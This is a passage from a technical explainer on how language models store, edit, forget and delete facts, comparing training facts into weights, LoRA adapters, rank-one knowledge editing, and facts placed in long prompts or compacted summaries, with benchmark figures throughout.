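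To save time, each pass (epoch) used only 30% of the triples. The chance of picking a triple was proportional to its loss when the model last saw it,

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ),

where the yₜ are the tokens of the object. The loss is high when the model gave the right object a low probability, so difficult triples came up more often. Every triple started with an artificial weight of one million, which gave nearly all of them a first turn before the selection began to favour the difficult ones. In a trial with about 1% of the data, the smaller T5 model reached 95% exact match after roughly 32,000 training steps with this method and 50,000 without it.

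At the end of training, He and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 of the training triples, in the training format. LLaMA-2 13B reached an F1 of 81.64% and T5-large reached 63.07%. These scores measure how well the models encoded the triples, but correct guesses may have raised them, because the most frequent 5% of relations account for 40.8 million of the 46 million triples and some common relations have predictable objects.

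All four models did better on entities and relations that occur often in the graph than on rare ones. Earlier exposure to the popular entities in general training is a more likely explanation for this gap than too few exposures to the rare triples, because the sampling method favoured triples that were difficult for the model. General training would have already stored some of the facts in the weights and produced distinctive internal vectors for the popular names. The larger LLaMA-2 model had no clear advantage over the smaller one on rare facts.

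The models could also use the stored facts outside the "Subject, Relation, Object" format, at least after fine-tuning on ordinary questions. He and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 11,400 PopQA questions and tested them on 2,900 others. Models that had first trained on Wikidata did considerably better than the original versions, and the more PopQA triples a model had memorised, the better it generally did.

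Models were much worse at reversing facts. For seven pairs of relations, such as "capital" and "capital of", He and colleagues chose 1,050 triples whose reverse was missing from the training data. Recall of the original triples rose steadily during training, but accuracy on the reversed ones hardly improved. Models were somewhat better at combining facts. After learning a person's place of birth and that place's country, they became better at naming the person's country of birth, although the improvement stopped well before they had finished memorising.

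### Why the large model missed facts

LLaMA-2 13B was big enough for the whole dataset. Choosing one of 10.5 million entities takes at most log₂ 10,500,000 ≈ 23.3 bits, so the objects of 46 million triples carry at most

46,000,000 × 23.3 ≈ 1.07 billion bits.

At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 26 billion bits. It also has to store the spelling of the entities' names, which the figure of 23.3 bits leaves out. A generous 100 bits for each of the 10.5 million names adds 1.05 billion bits, which brings the total to about 8% of capacity. The weights also have to keep what the model learned before, but lack of room probably doesn't explain why the model missed nearly a fifth of the score.

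Lack of repetition is a better explanation. LLaMA-2 trained for 20 epochs with 30% of the triples in each, so each triple appeared only six times on average. That is far below both the 100 exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 1 bit per parameter and the minimum of about 35 passes that Lu and colleagues found. Training also never triggered the rule that He and colleagues had set to stop it once scores levelled off. But more repetition would lengthen a run that already occupied eight data-centre processors for about 300 hours, at about 15 hours per epoch.

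T5-large, by contrast, has about 770 million parameters, which could store 1.5 billion bits at the best rate. That is less than the 2.1 billion bits estimated for objects and names together. Predictable objects and familiar names would lower that estimate, but limited capacity may well have contributed to the model's lower score.

A newer and much larger run used varied text instead of bare triples. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model devise its own ways of studying a document, then trained on the text this produced. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on the relevant source documents answered 66% of a set of SimpleQA questions based on Wikipedia, compared with about 16% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents. Lin and colleagues then trained a general Wikipedia expert of the same size, WikiExpert-8B, on 1 trillion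 generated tokens. It outperformed models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions. The result is consistent with the experiments on invented biographies, where varied wording let a model recall facts it could otherwise only recite. However, the method used a lot of training text, since 1 trillion tokens is more than 30 times as much as English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain by Allen-Zhu and Li's count.

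The direction a model reads in may also affect how well it learns new facts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, continued training several models on new Wikipedia-style facts. Models that read only from left to right, as nearly all current chatbots do, were 23% less accurate on the new facts than models that read the text on both sides of a gap, as BERT does. The bidirectional models available for testing are small, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold at the size of current systems.

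### One adapter per film

Instead of training the whole model, developers can leave it unchanged and put the new facts in an adapter. The common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W₀ by

W = W₀ + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. A matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns has 4 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the adapter for it has only 32,000.

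In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter on Qwen3.5-2B for each of 150 films from MetaQA, a film knowledge graph with questions. They trained each adapter on a short text listing the film's triples and on eight questions with answers. They then tested it on four other questions about the film, giving the model only the question.

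For these films, the unmodified model's exact-match score was only 0.007 on relations with a single answer, such as the director or release year. With the film's own adapter, the score was 0.250, a gain of 0.243 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.319). The adapters had therefore stored facts that the model could use for new questions, but three-quarters of the answers were still wrong, even though each adapter held facts about only one film. Exact match may understate performance. On relations with several answers, such as a film's tags, the score was zero because the model added extra words to its answers, but 85% of its replies about tags contained a valid tag.

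A system with many adapters needs a way to choose the right one. Pulici and colleagues removed the right adapter for each of 30 films and tried substitutes from 120 others. They chose the substitute by comparing the question with each film's text, or by comparing the adapters' weights. Neither method improved on the unmodified model, while the film's own adapter raised the score by 0.283. This is unsurprising, since two similar films usually have different directors.

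This negative result is narrower than it sounds. Pulici and colleagues point out that ordinary title matching would find the right adapter for the many questions that name a film, because each film has exactly one adapter. Title matching is the same entity resolution that a graph store needs, and it has the same weakness when films share a title. Pulici and colleagues excluded such films because adapters trained under a shared title often couldn't reproduce even their own training answers.

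The two methods differ most in storage. An adapter takes up 10.4 MiB, while the text of a typical film's triples takes up 188 bytes, about 58,000 times less. Adapters for a million entities would need around 10 TiB. But using an adapter shortens the prompt for each question by about 60 tokens, because the triples are left out. Correcting one release date requires retraining that film's adapter. Pulici and colleagues conclude that adapters suit facts that are stable and often requested.

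### How to edit a single fact

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact without training the whole model further. Meng and colleagues built a method called ROME on their causal-tracing experiments. It treats a feed-forward matrix as an associative memory. Suppose someone wants a model to name Irvin Kershner as the director of *Star Wars*. ROME takes the vector at the last token of the subject, *Star Wars*, as the key k. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Irvin Kershner" when the matrix returns v for that key.

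The remaining task is to find a change Δ to the matrix W₀ such that (W₀ + Δ)k = v, while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of K₀ be a large sample of other keys, whose outputs should stay the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, set this out as a minimisation of the total squared change in those outputs, ‖ΔK₀‖². The solution is

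Δ = (v − W₀k) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where C = K₀K₀ᵀ.

The first factor is the correction, the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the matrix returns now. The rest is a single row of numbers that decides which inputs receive the correction. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, so this is known as a rank-one update. For any other key k′, the output shifts by the correction multiplied by

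(kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

In the earlier example of two similar films, the key for *Star Wars* was (1, 0) and the key for its sequel was (0.96, 0.28). If C treats all directions alike, the sequel receives 96% of a correction meant for *Star Wars*. If C instead gives the sequel's direction 100 times the weight of the direction at right angles to it (C = I + 99k₂k₂ᵀ), the sequel receives only 11%, but the update becomes 3.2 times as large. Protecting a similar key therefore takes a bigger change to the weights, which can change the outputs for keys that the sample K₀ doesn't represent well.

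The key also contains less information than a database key. If a prompt names the film first, the model processes the end of the name before it reaches the relation. The key for the film's director is then the same as the key for its release year, so one value has to supply both facts.

A method called MEMIT extends this to a batch of edits. With the new keys in K₁ and the wanted values in V₁, it minimises

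λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖ΔK₀‖².

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between making the edits and preserving old behaviour. MEMIT solves for all the edits together, so it can find a compromise between edits with similar keys. Batches of thousands of edits work reasonably well.

### Many edits in succession

In practice, changes arrive one after another. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) measured the number of changes by comparing snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024. After filtering, they turned the new and changed triples into 506,035 questions, or about 3,350 a day. They presented these questions to five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in eight large batches, one after another.

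ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits, which is only a few hours' worth of changes. WISE, which keeps its edits in separate copies of some weights, lasted longer but was no more accurate than the unedited model within 10,000 edits. Plain LoRA fine-tuning outperformed these specialised methods at scale. It worked well for about 100,000 questions before the model began to forget, and blending each new adapter with the previous ones kept it stable for longer. Storing the updates as text, without changing the weights, gave the best results. When Thede and colleagues put the two closest matches in the prompt, models answered 79% of reworded questions correctly, though each answer took up to twice as long.

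Liu and colleagues attribute the breakdown to growth in the weights. If each edit protects the model's original facts but ignores earlier edits, the total change can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If it also protects the keys of earlier edits, the total change can grow only with the logarithm of that number. Liu and colleagues derived an update that keeps a running sum of all keys so far and produces the same weights after every edit as making all the edits so far in a single batch. Its total change stays below a fixed limit. The equivalence is exact only if the edits to different layers are independent.

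In a test with Llama 3 8B, two existing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, had failed by 2,000 successive edits, while the new method still worked after 10,000. On Qwen3-8B, 91.3% of the edits gave the new answer to the original prompt after 10,000 edits, down from 98.8% after the first 1,000. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5% over the same stretch. So collapse is a fault of particular update rules, not an unavoidable result of editing weights. But only 49% of the edits worked when the prompt was reworded. And 10,000 edits correspond to about three days of the Wikidata changes that Thede and colleagues collected.

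Another explanation concerns the directions in which edits push the weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that general abilities depend on the strongest directions in a weight matrix, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting those directions improved several editing methods in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, instead attribute the damage to changes in the weakest directions of a model's internal vectors, where a small change is large compared with the normal signal. The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns the weights and the other the vectors that pass through them. There is still no agreed way to predict how many edits a model can take.

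### Facts that should follow from an edit

If a model is edited to say that Kershner directed *Star Wars*, it should also include the film in a list of Kershner's films and give Philadelphia as the birthplace of the film's director. Ren and colleagues tested whether edits carry over to such implied facts, which is called portability. They compared editing methods on several models and judged complete answers. Earlier tests had often checked only whether the edited model preferred the right next tokens, and single edits had looked almost perfect by that standard.

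The table gives their results as percentages for a reasoning model, a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. AlphaEdit limits its changes to directions that the protected keys don't use. SCR looks up the relevant update in a text store and puts it in the prompt, without changing the weights.

| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Unrelated facts | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
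| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME, single edits | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| ROME, successive edits | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, single edits | 43.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| AlphaEdit, successive edits | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR, single updates | 85.0 | 84.0 | 15.5 | 41.9 |
| SCR, successive updates | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Models edited with AlphaEdit still worked after successive edits but did barely better than the unedited model on implied facts. One reason is that the edit changes what the matrix returns for *Star Wars*, while the question about Kershner's films starts from a different key. An edited reasoning model may also begin with the new answer and then return to the old one, because its reasoning draws on related facts that the edit didn't change.

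Text in the prompt did much better, but SCR still failed on more than half of the implied facts. In the study by Thede and colleagues, retrieval hardly improved answers to multi-hop questions, because the search found both of the necessary facts only 10% of the time. These comparisons used small models, and Ren and colleagues completed theirs before the more stable update by Liu and colleagues appeared.

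Training on richer material may help more than improving the mathematics of weight edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a method that introduces each new fact in a story, then trains the model on questions that require reasoning with it. On multi-hop questions about changed facts, this method stayed well ahead of the others through five successive batches, with only a modest loss on the earlier batches. It takes more work per fact than changing a triple.

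### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Developers more often add facts by ordinary fine-tuning, but in 2024 Gekhman and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on facts they didn't know began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They asked each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model was always right and as new if it was never right. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts outside the training set.

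In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the other known facts peaked at 93%. As it then memorised the new facts, that accuracy fell to 78%. A model trained only on known facts stayed at 96%, so learning the new facts caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning itself. Houliston and colleagues also found that models lost some general ability when they memorised facts in their weights.

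A model may forget old facts when it learns new ones because it runs out of capacity or because similar keys interfere with each other. To tell these apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million invented places, accuracy on real facts fell by 39 percentage points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the identifiers. This suggests interference, because a shortage of capacity should have done similar harm in both cases.

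Names with one or two pieces replaced by random characters gave intermediate results. The next table is for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine, before fine-tuning, between the model's vectors for the new names and its vectors for real cities. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (percentage points) |
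|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The associative memory predicts this pattern. By the update rule given earlier, training on a new fact with key k_new and object vector v_new shifts the output for an old fact with key k_old by

η (v_new − Σₒ pₒvₒ)(k_new·k_old).

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. Real new films, people and places have realistic names, so updates from a knowledge graph resemble the harmful case. Graph stores avoid this interference by identifying entities with arbitrary codes, like the random identifiers in this experiment.

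Several remedies reduce the loss of known facts. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalised the model for moving away from the output probabilities it had before training on the new facts. The loss on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty. Developers who want to teach a format rather than facts can train only the attention layers. Trained this way, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% of the old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training also helps.

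Rehearsing earlier material is another option. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, wrote facts into models with 4-bit weights in several rounds. Without rehearsal, after five more rounds the model kept 19% of what it had learned in the first. When every round included a sample of the earlier material, it kept 85%. However, the model learned less and less in later rounds, and some measures of its general ability declined.

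The old facts may not have disappeared from the weights. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, compared Llama 3.1 8B models fine-tuned on known and on unknown facts. With a plain question, the model trained on known facts scored 40.3% on a test of entity facts, and the model trained on unknown facts scored 28.3%. With more help in the prompt, such as sample questions and answers at the start, the scores rose to 43.5% and 41.6%. A prompt can't restore facts that training has erased, so much of the original gap must have been a failure of recall. Kaplan and colleagues likewise suggest that interference may damage a model's ability to recall a fact without erasing the fact itself.

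### Memorise first, generalise later

The biography experiments suggested that repeating a fact in a single form leaves it almost useless. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) found a way to make such facts usable. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 epochs to memorise bare pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned it for one epoch on questions about some of the pairs, such as who Gene Finley's mother is.

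After the first phase, the model got 36% of ordinary questions right. Fine-tuning on 50 facts per relation with one question wording raised this to 76% for wordings it hadn't seen, and two wordings raised it to 93%. The skill also carried over to German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For the "author" relation, training on one fact with one question for eight epochs was enough to reach about 75%. More memorising in the first phase made fine-tuning more effective. During fine-tuning, the model's vector for the meaningless token moved closer to its vectors for real questions about the same relation, which may explain these results.

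Differences in the keys probably explain why these results seem to contradict the biography experiments. A fixed biography ties a person's employer to all the details before it. In "Gene Finley [X]", only the name and the token come before the answer, so the model stores the object under a key that an ordinary question can nearly match. Wu and colleagues also started from a model that could already interpret questions. Bare triples are therefore well suited to memorising facts from a knowledge graph, provided some training on questions follows.

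Rote learning helped less with reversed and combined facts. After memorising who is whose mother, the model answered 26% of reversed questions correctly, up from zero, but only because the second phase included reversed examples for other pairs. On questions that combined two facts, accuracy rose from 14% to 36%. With the relevant facts in the prompt, the same model scored 100% on reversed questions and 95% on combined ones.

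Wu and colleagues also looked for the side effect that Gekhman and colleagues had reported. The model retained facts about unrelated relations through both phases, but training did affect existing facts about the five relations it covered. This agrees with the interference account. It offers only limited reassurance, because Wu and colleagues added 500 facts, whereas Kaplan and colleagues added 8,000 in their fine-tuning experiment.

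### Deleting a fact

After a fact is deleted from a model, the model should be unable to give it even when someone rewords the question, reverses it, supplies part of the original text or lets the model think first. Facts from which the model could infer the answer may have to be deleted too, while everything else should stay. No finite set of questions can prove that a deletion is complete, since an untested wording might still elicit the fact.

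Editing is a poor way to remove a fact from a model's weights. An edit makes a different answer more likely, but it doesn't search for the old fact and remove it. The results of Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit may outweigh the old fact and leave it where it was. Edited reasoning models have drifted back to outdated answers, which is consistent with this. A wrong answer or a refusal doesn't prove that a fact is gone either, since models often fail to recall facts that they have encoded.

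The most dependable way to remove a fact from the weights is to delete every document that states or implies it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining a large model is far too expensive to do for one fact, and finding all the relevant documents is hard.

Facts are much easier to delete if developers planned for deletion when they added them. In the experiment by Pulici and colleagues, discarding a film's adapter returns the model exactly to its earlier state. The in-cell method of Liu and colleagues allows something similar without keeping one adapter per entity. It changes 4-bit weights, which are rounded numbers, by amounts so small that rounding would undo them. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released model bit for bit. Both methods remove a whole adapter or update at once, so deleting a single triple means training a replacement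 without it. Neither method can remove anything the base model learned in its original training.

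## Facts in the prompt and their limits

Putting facts in the prompt avoids most of the trouble with changing weights. Someone can correct a release date by editing one line of text, or delete it by removing the line, and the next answer can use the new version. However, the model has to process the facts again in every new conversation and keep them in its context while it answers, and the context can hold only a limited amount of text.

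### How attention looks up a fact

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "Star Wars: directed by George Lucas" and "The Empire Strikes Back: directed by Irvin Kershner", followed by a question about who directed the second film. As the model reads, each attention head multiplies the vector at every position by fixed weight matrices to get two shorter vectors, a key k and a value v. At the position where the answer is due, it computes a third vector, the query q, in the same way. The head then compares the query with the keys of all positions so far and turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1, a step known as softmax:

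αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d).

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ. If the key at "Irvin" matches the query best, most of the output comes from the value at that position, and the model can copy the name into its answer. This match is possible because earlier layers bring information about the film and the relation into the position of "Irvin", so its key can represent something like "director of *The Empire Strikes Back*".

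Attention computes its keys and values from the prompt, whereas a feed-forward layer stores them in its weights. Processing the prompt doesn't change the matrices that produce attention's keys and values, so once the software discards them, the fact is gone until someone supplies the text again.

Attention also separates similar facts better than the simple associative memory, in which Kershner scored only slightly higher than Lucas, 1 to 0.96. Attention keeps a separate key and value for each position, and the vectors it learns can be long enough to widen small differences between scores. If the two scores were 100 and 96, the right position would get 98% of the attention weight.

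A longer prompt needs a larger margin. If the right key leads each of N − 1 others by m, its weight is

α = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−m)).

If an attention head scores the relevant fact 4 points above each of the others, that fact gets 98% of the head's attention when the prompt contains two facts, but less than 1% when it contains 7,000. A margin of 15 points raises the share to 99.8% with 7,000 facts. The necessary margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a well-trained head can pick one line out of thousands.

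### What a fact costs in working memory

Software normally saves the keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every token of the answer. This key-value cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads per layer × numbers per head × bytes per number

for each token, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that researchers were still testing in late 2026, has 36 layers, eight key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. With 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token.

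A fact written as a sentence is typically about 27 tokens long, or about 100 bytes of text, but it occupies about 4 MB in Qwen3-8B's key-value cache. Lu and colleagues estimate that storing a Wikidata triple in the weights takes 67 parameters, which is 134 bytes at 16 bits per parameter. The cached fact is about 30,000 times larger, though it is stored only temporarily. Filling Qwen3-8B's longest supported window of 131,072 tokens takes 19.3 GB, more than the 16.4 GB for the model's weights, and holds fewer than 5,000 such facts. Some newer designs compress the cache, but its size still grows with the length of the prompt.

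### Seven thousand facts in one prompt

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) directly tested how well a prompt works as a store of facts. They put between 10 and 10,000 invented drug measurements in a prompt, such as how strongly compound DRG-0042 binds to target TGT-017. The model had to return the exact number for a given drug, target and type of measurement.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions almost perfectly with 10 to 7,000 facts in its prompt. The 7,000 facts filled 97.5% of its 200,000-token window. Zahn and Chana asked 150 questions at each of the larger sizes, 30 in each of five runs. The model made one mistake at 3,000 facts, one at 5,000 and none at 7,000. Even a perfect score on 150 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%.

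In another test, the prompt held 1,000 facts about 20 drugs and 50 gene mutations, many of them differing only in the name of the mutation, and Claude answered every question correctly. Zahn and Chana had expected similar facts to interfere with each other, because in Zahn's earlier work, the recall of models with linear attention fell to 30–45% with 20 similar facts and to 5–7% with 75. Linear attention adds all keys and values into one matrix of fixed size, while full attention avoids this interference by keeping every key.

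Accuracy was still perfect with 7,200 facts in the prompt, dropped at 7,300 and was zero at 7,400. At 8,000 facts, the prompt had about 216,000 tokens and the request failed before the model could process the prompt.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did much worse. It failed every question at 3,000 facts, or about 81,000 tokens, although its context window holds 128,000. At 1,000 and 2,000 facts, it scored 93% in one run and zero in the other four. Zahn and Chana suggest that a hard limit or systematic refusals caused this, and the all-or-nothing pattern fits either explanation better than a gradual loss of facts. So this failure is weak evidence of how many facts a prompt can hold.

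They compared the prompt with keyed records, which they call Knowledge Objects. A small model extracts the subject and relation from the question, software fetches the record stored under that pair, and a larger model uses the record to write the answer. This scored 100% at every size, but exact lookup is almost guaranteed to do so because it returns whatever someone stored under the key. The step that produces the key can fail, and accuracy fell to 80% when questions described the relation in an unusual way. Zahn's contact address is at Coretx, apparently a company, so he may have a commercial interest in such memory systems.

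Similarity search also overcame the size limit. It represents the question and each fact as a vector (an embedding) and puts the five closest facts in the prompt. It scored 100% with up to 10,000 facts. But on a separate set of 40 trial reports, in ten groups of four near-duplicates, it ranked the right report first only 20% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from picking at random within the right group. Keyed lookup found the right report every time. Claude was not tested with these reports in its prompt, but its perfect score on 1,000 similar facts suggests that a model with all the reports in its prompt can distinguish near-duplicates that similarity search confuses.

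Putting every fact in the prompt is expensive, though. Zahn and Chana put the cost at $0.57 per question with 7,000 facts in the prompt and about $0.002 with keyed lookup. The higher figure assumes full price for the whole prompt each time. Providers charge less for a prompt they have already processed and cached, so the gap shrinks when users ask many questions about the same facts.

A large knowledge graph far exceeds any of these sizes. At 27 tokens per fact, the 46 million Wikidata triples that He and colleagues trained into a model would take about 1.24 billion tokens, or 1,240 windows of a million tokens each. Reading them once would cost about $12,400 at $10 per million input tokens, the price on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Storing them in a cache like Qwen3-8B's would take 183 TB. Even a terse format of 10 tokens per fact would need 460 million tokens. The prompt can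 therefore hold only a small selection from such a graph, and another program has to choose it.

### Finding one fact and finding all of them

Claude's near-perfect recall seems to contradict *Lost in the Middle*, a well-known 2023 preprint by Nelson Liu and colleagues. It found that models used information at the beginning or end of a long prompt more reliably than information in the middle. Zahn and Chana suggest that their questions were easier because each had one exact match, while the earlier experiments used ordinary passages of text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier study also included a lookup task with random identifiers, and some models of the time missed entries in the middle there too. Improvements in the models probably matter more.

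On newer tests, models have quickly improved at single lookups. In MRCR, a test published by OpenAI, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the version with eight such requests to test retrieval in 26 models. GPT-5.2 averaged 88 over prompts of up to 128,000 tokens but 47 over prompts of up to a million. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 85 to 50. In September 2026, four months after that study, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on prompts of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

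The best models now have little trouble finding a single item, even in very long prompts. A graph store also answers queries that return many items or follow several links, and these are harder for models.

GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, comes closest to putting a knowledge graph in the prompt. It fills the context window with the edges of a directed graph whose nodes have random codes for names. One task asks for a node's parents, which are all the nodes with an edge pointing to it. The other asks for a breadth-first search, which here means finding all nodes exactly a given number of steps away. In June 2026, Anthropic published these F1 scores, in percent:

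| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

Anthropic took the GPT-5.5 scores from OpenAI and corrected an ambiguity in the scoring of its own models, so the comparison between companies is approximate. Finding a node's parents means following edges backwards, like asking which films George Lucas directed when each line starts with the film. Mythos 5 did this almost perfectly, but it lost accuracy when it had to collect nodes over several steps, especially in the longer prompts. A graph store returns the complete set in both tasks.

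Counting and comparing items across a long text is also harder than finding a single item. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), a set of long-document tasks, models averaged above 80 on basic retrieval but 57.72 on combining scattered information by meaning. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports a similar gap on simulated business documents. With 128,000 tokens of text, Qwen3-235B scored 92.3% on questions about single documents and 75.5% on questions that required counting or comparing across documents. A smaller model, Qwen3-Next-80B, fell from 92.6% to 59.6% on the counting and comparing questions as the text grew from 32,000 tokens to 200,000.

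When a model has to list every match in its prompt, one omission makes the list incomplete. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol about 120,000 tokens of documents about 160 people and asked for everyone who met three to five conditions. Five people qualified each time, and the model named the right five in 58% of cases. In another task, it had to find the 15 memos, out of 700 with 2,500 statements, that contradicted what other memos established. It found exactly the right 15 in 44% of cases. But it solved 94% of tasks in which it had to go through eight steps in a set of 320 records, using each result to find the next record.

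Pham and colleagues also let the model work with files and run programs. One such set-up, mini-swe-agent, raised accuracy on the contradictory memos from 44% to 100% at about half the cost, but lowered accuracy on the search for people from 58% to 42%. An efficient way to find the contradictions is to collect the statements in a table or graph and check them systematically. The search for people depends on interpretation, such as recognising that someone who is fond of watermelon enjoys fruit. Structured records seem to help most when the meaning of each fact is already clear.

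Zahn and Chana wrote 19 questions that each required two linked facts from a set of 500, such as the potency of the drug that inhibits both the proteins EGFR and ALK. The model answered 31.6% correctly with all 500 facts in the prompt, 78.9% with keyed records, and none correctly without any facts.

These percentages are 6 and 15 right answers out of 19, so their 95% intervals are wide, at about 15–54% and 57–91%. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The keyed system also split each question into separate lookups, which may explain part of its advantage. All its errors came from questions it split wrongly.

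The result also shouldn't be generalized to all current models, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on chains of eight steps. Small models still struggle with such chains. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B found four planted strings in all 30 trials at each length up to 28,000 tokens. But when the model had to track a variable through six dependent updates, its score fell from 30 out of 30 at 2,000 tokens to 10 out of 30 at 28,000.

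### What a summary leaves out

Long conversations and tasks eventually fill the context window. A common response is compaction, in which the model replaces earlier text with a shorter summary. To measure the loss, Zahn and Chana had Claude condense 2,000 drug facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then tested it on 20 of the facts, chosen at random. Claude answered 40% correctly and said that it lacked the information for the other 60%.

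The 60% loss is probably an underestimate. If the 3,000-character summary kept 40% of the 2,000 facts, it would have fewer than four characters for each, barely enough for the number and none for the drug and the target. The 20 questions asked are a small sample and may have been unusually easy to answer from the summary.

In a second experiment, Zahn and Chana found much heavier losses for the same model, and they don't explain the difference. The table gives the percentage of facts that four models could still report after summarising.

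| Reduction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 2-fold | 25 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 5-fold | 0 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| 10-fold | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 20-fold | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Zahn and Chana conclude that compaction loss is a property of the architecture. The counting argument supports this for large reductions, because a short text can't hold thousands of unrelated numbers, but not for a twofold reduction. Each fact took up about 55 characters, much of it repeated wording, so a table of codes and numbers could probably hold all of them in half the space. The losses at that ratio therefore reflect how the models summarised the facts, with Opus keeping 80% of them and GPT-5.4 keeping none.

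Compaction can also remove instructions. Zahn and Chana included 20 unusual requirements in a simulated project conversation of 88 turns, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of three. After one round of compaction 91% of them remained, after two rounds 62%, and after three rounds 46%. The model had reported that a drug measurement was missing, but here it used ordinary defaults without indicating that any requirements had been lost. Users may therefore not notice a lost requirement until it causes a fault.

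Developers are starting to rely less on repeated summaries. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the text of earlier windows, so it can recover a requirement that its notes omit. The full record stays in an external store instead of the prompt, and the model reads back only what it needs.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

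A correct fact in the prompt is useful only if the model follows it. For example, a model trained on old announcements may have stored 31 January 2025 as the release date of *Mickey 17*, while the prompt gives the correct date, 7 March. Which date the model gives depends on the model, the fact and how the prompt presents it.

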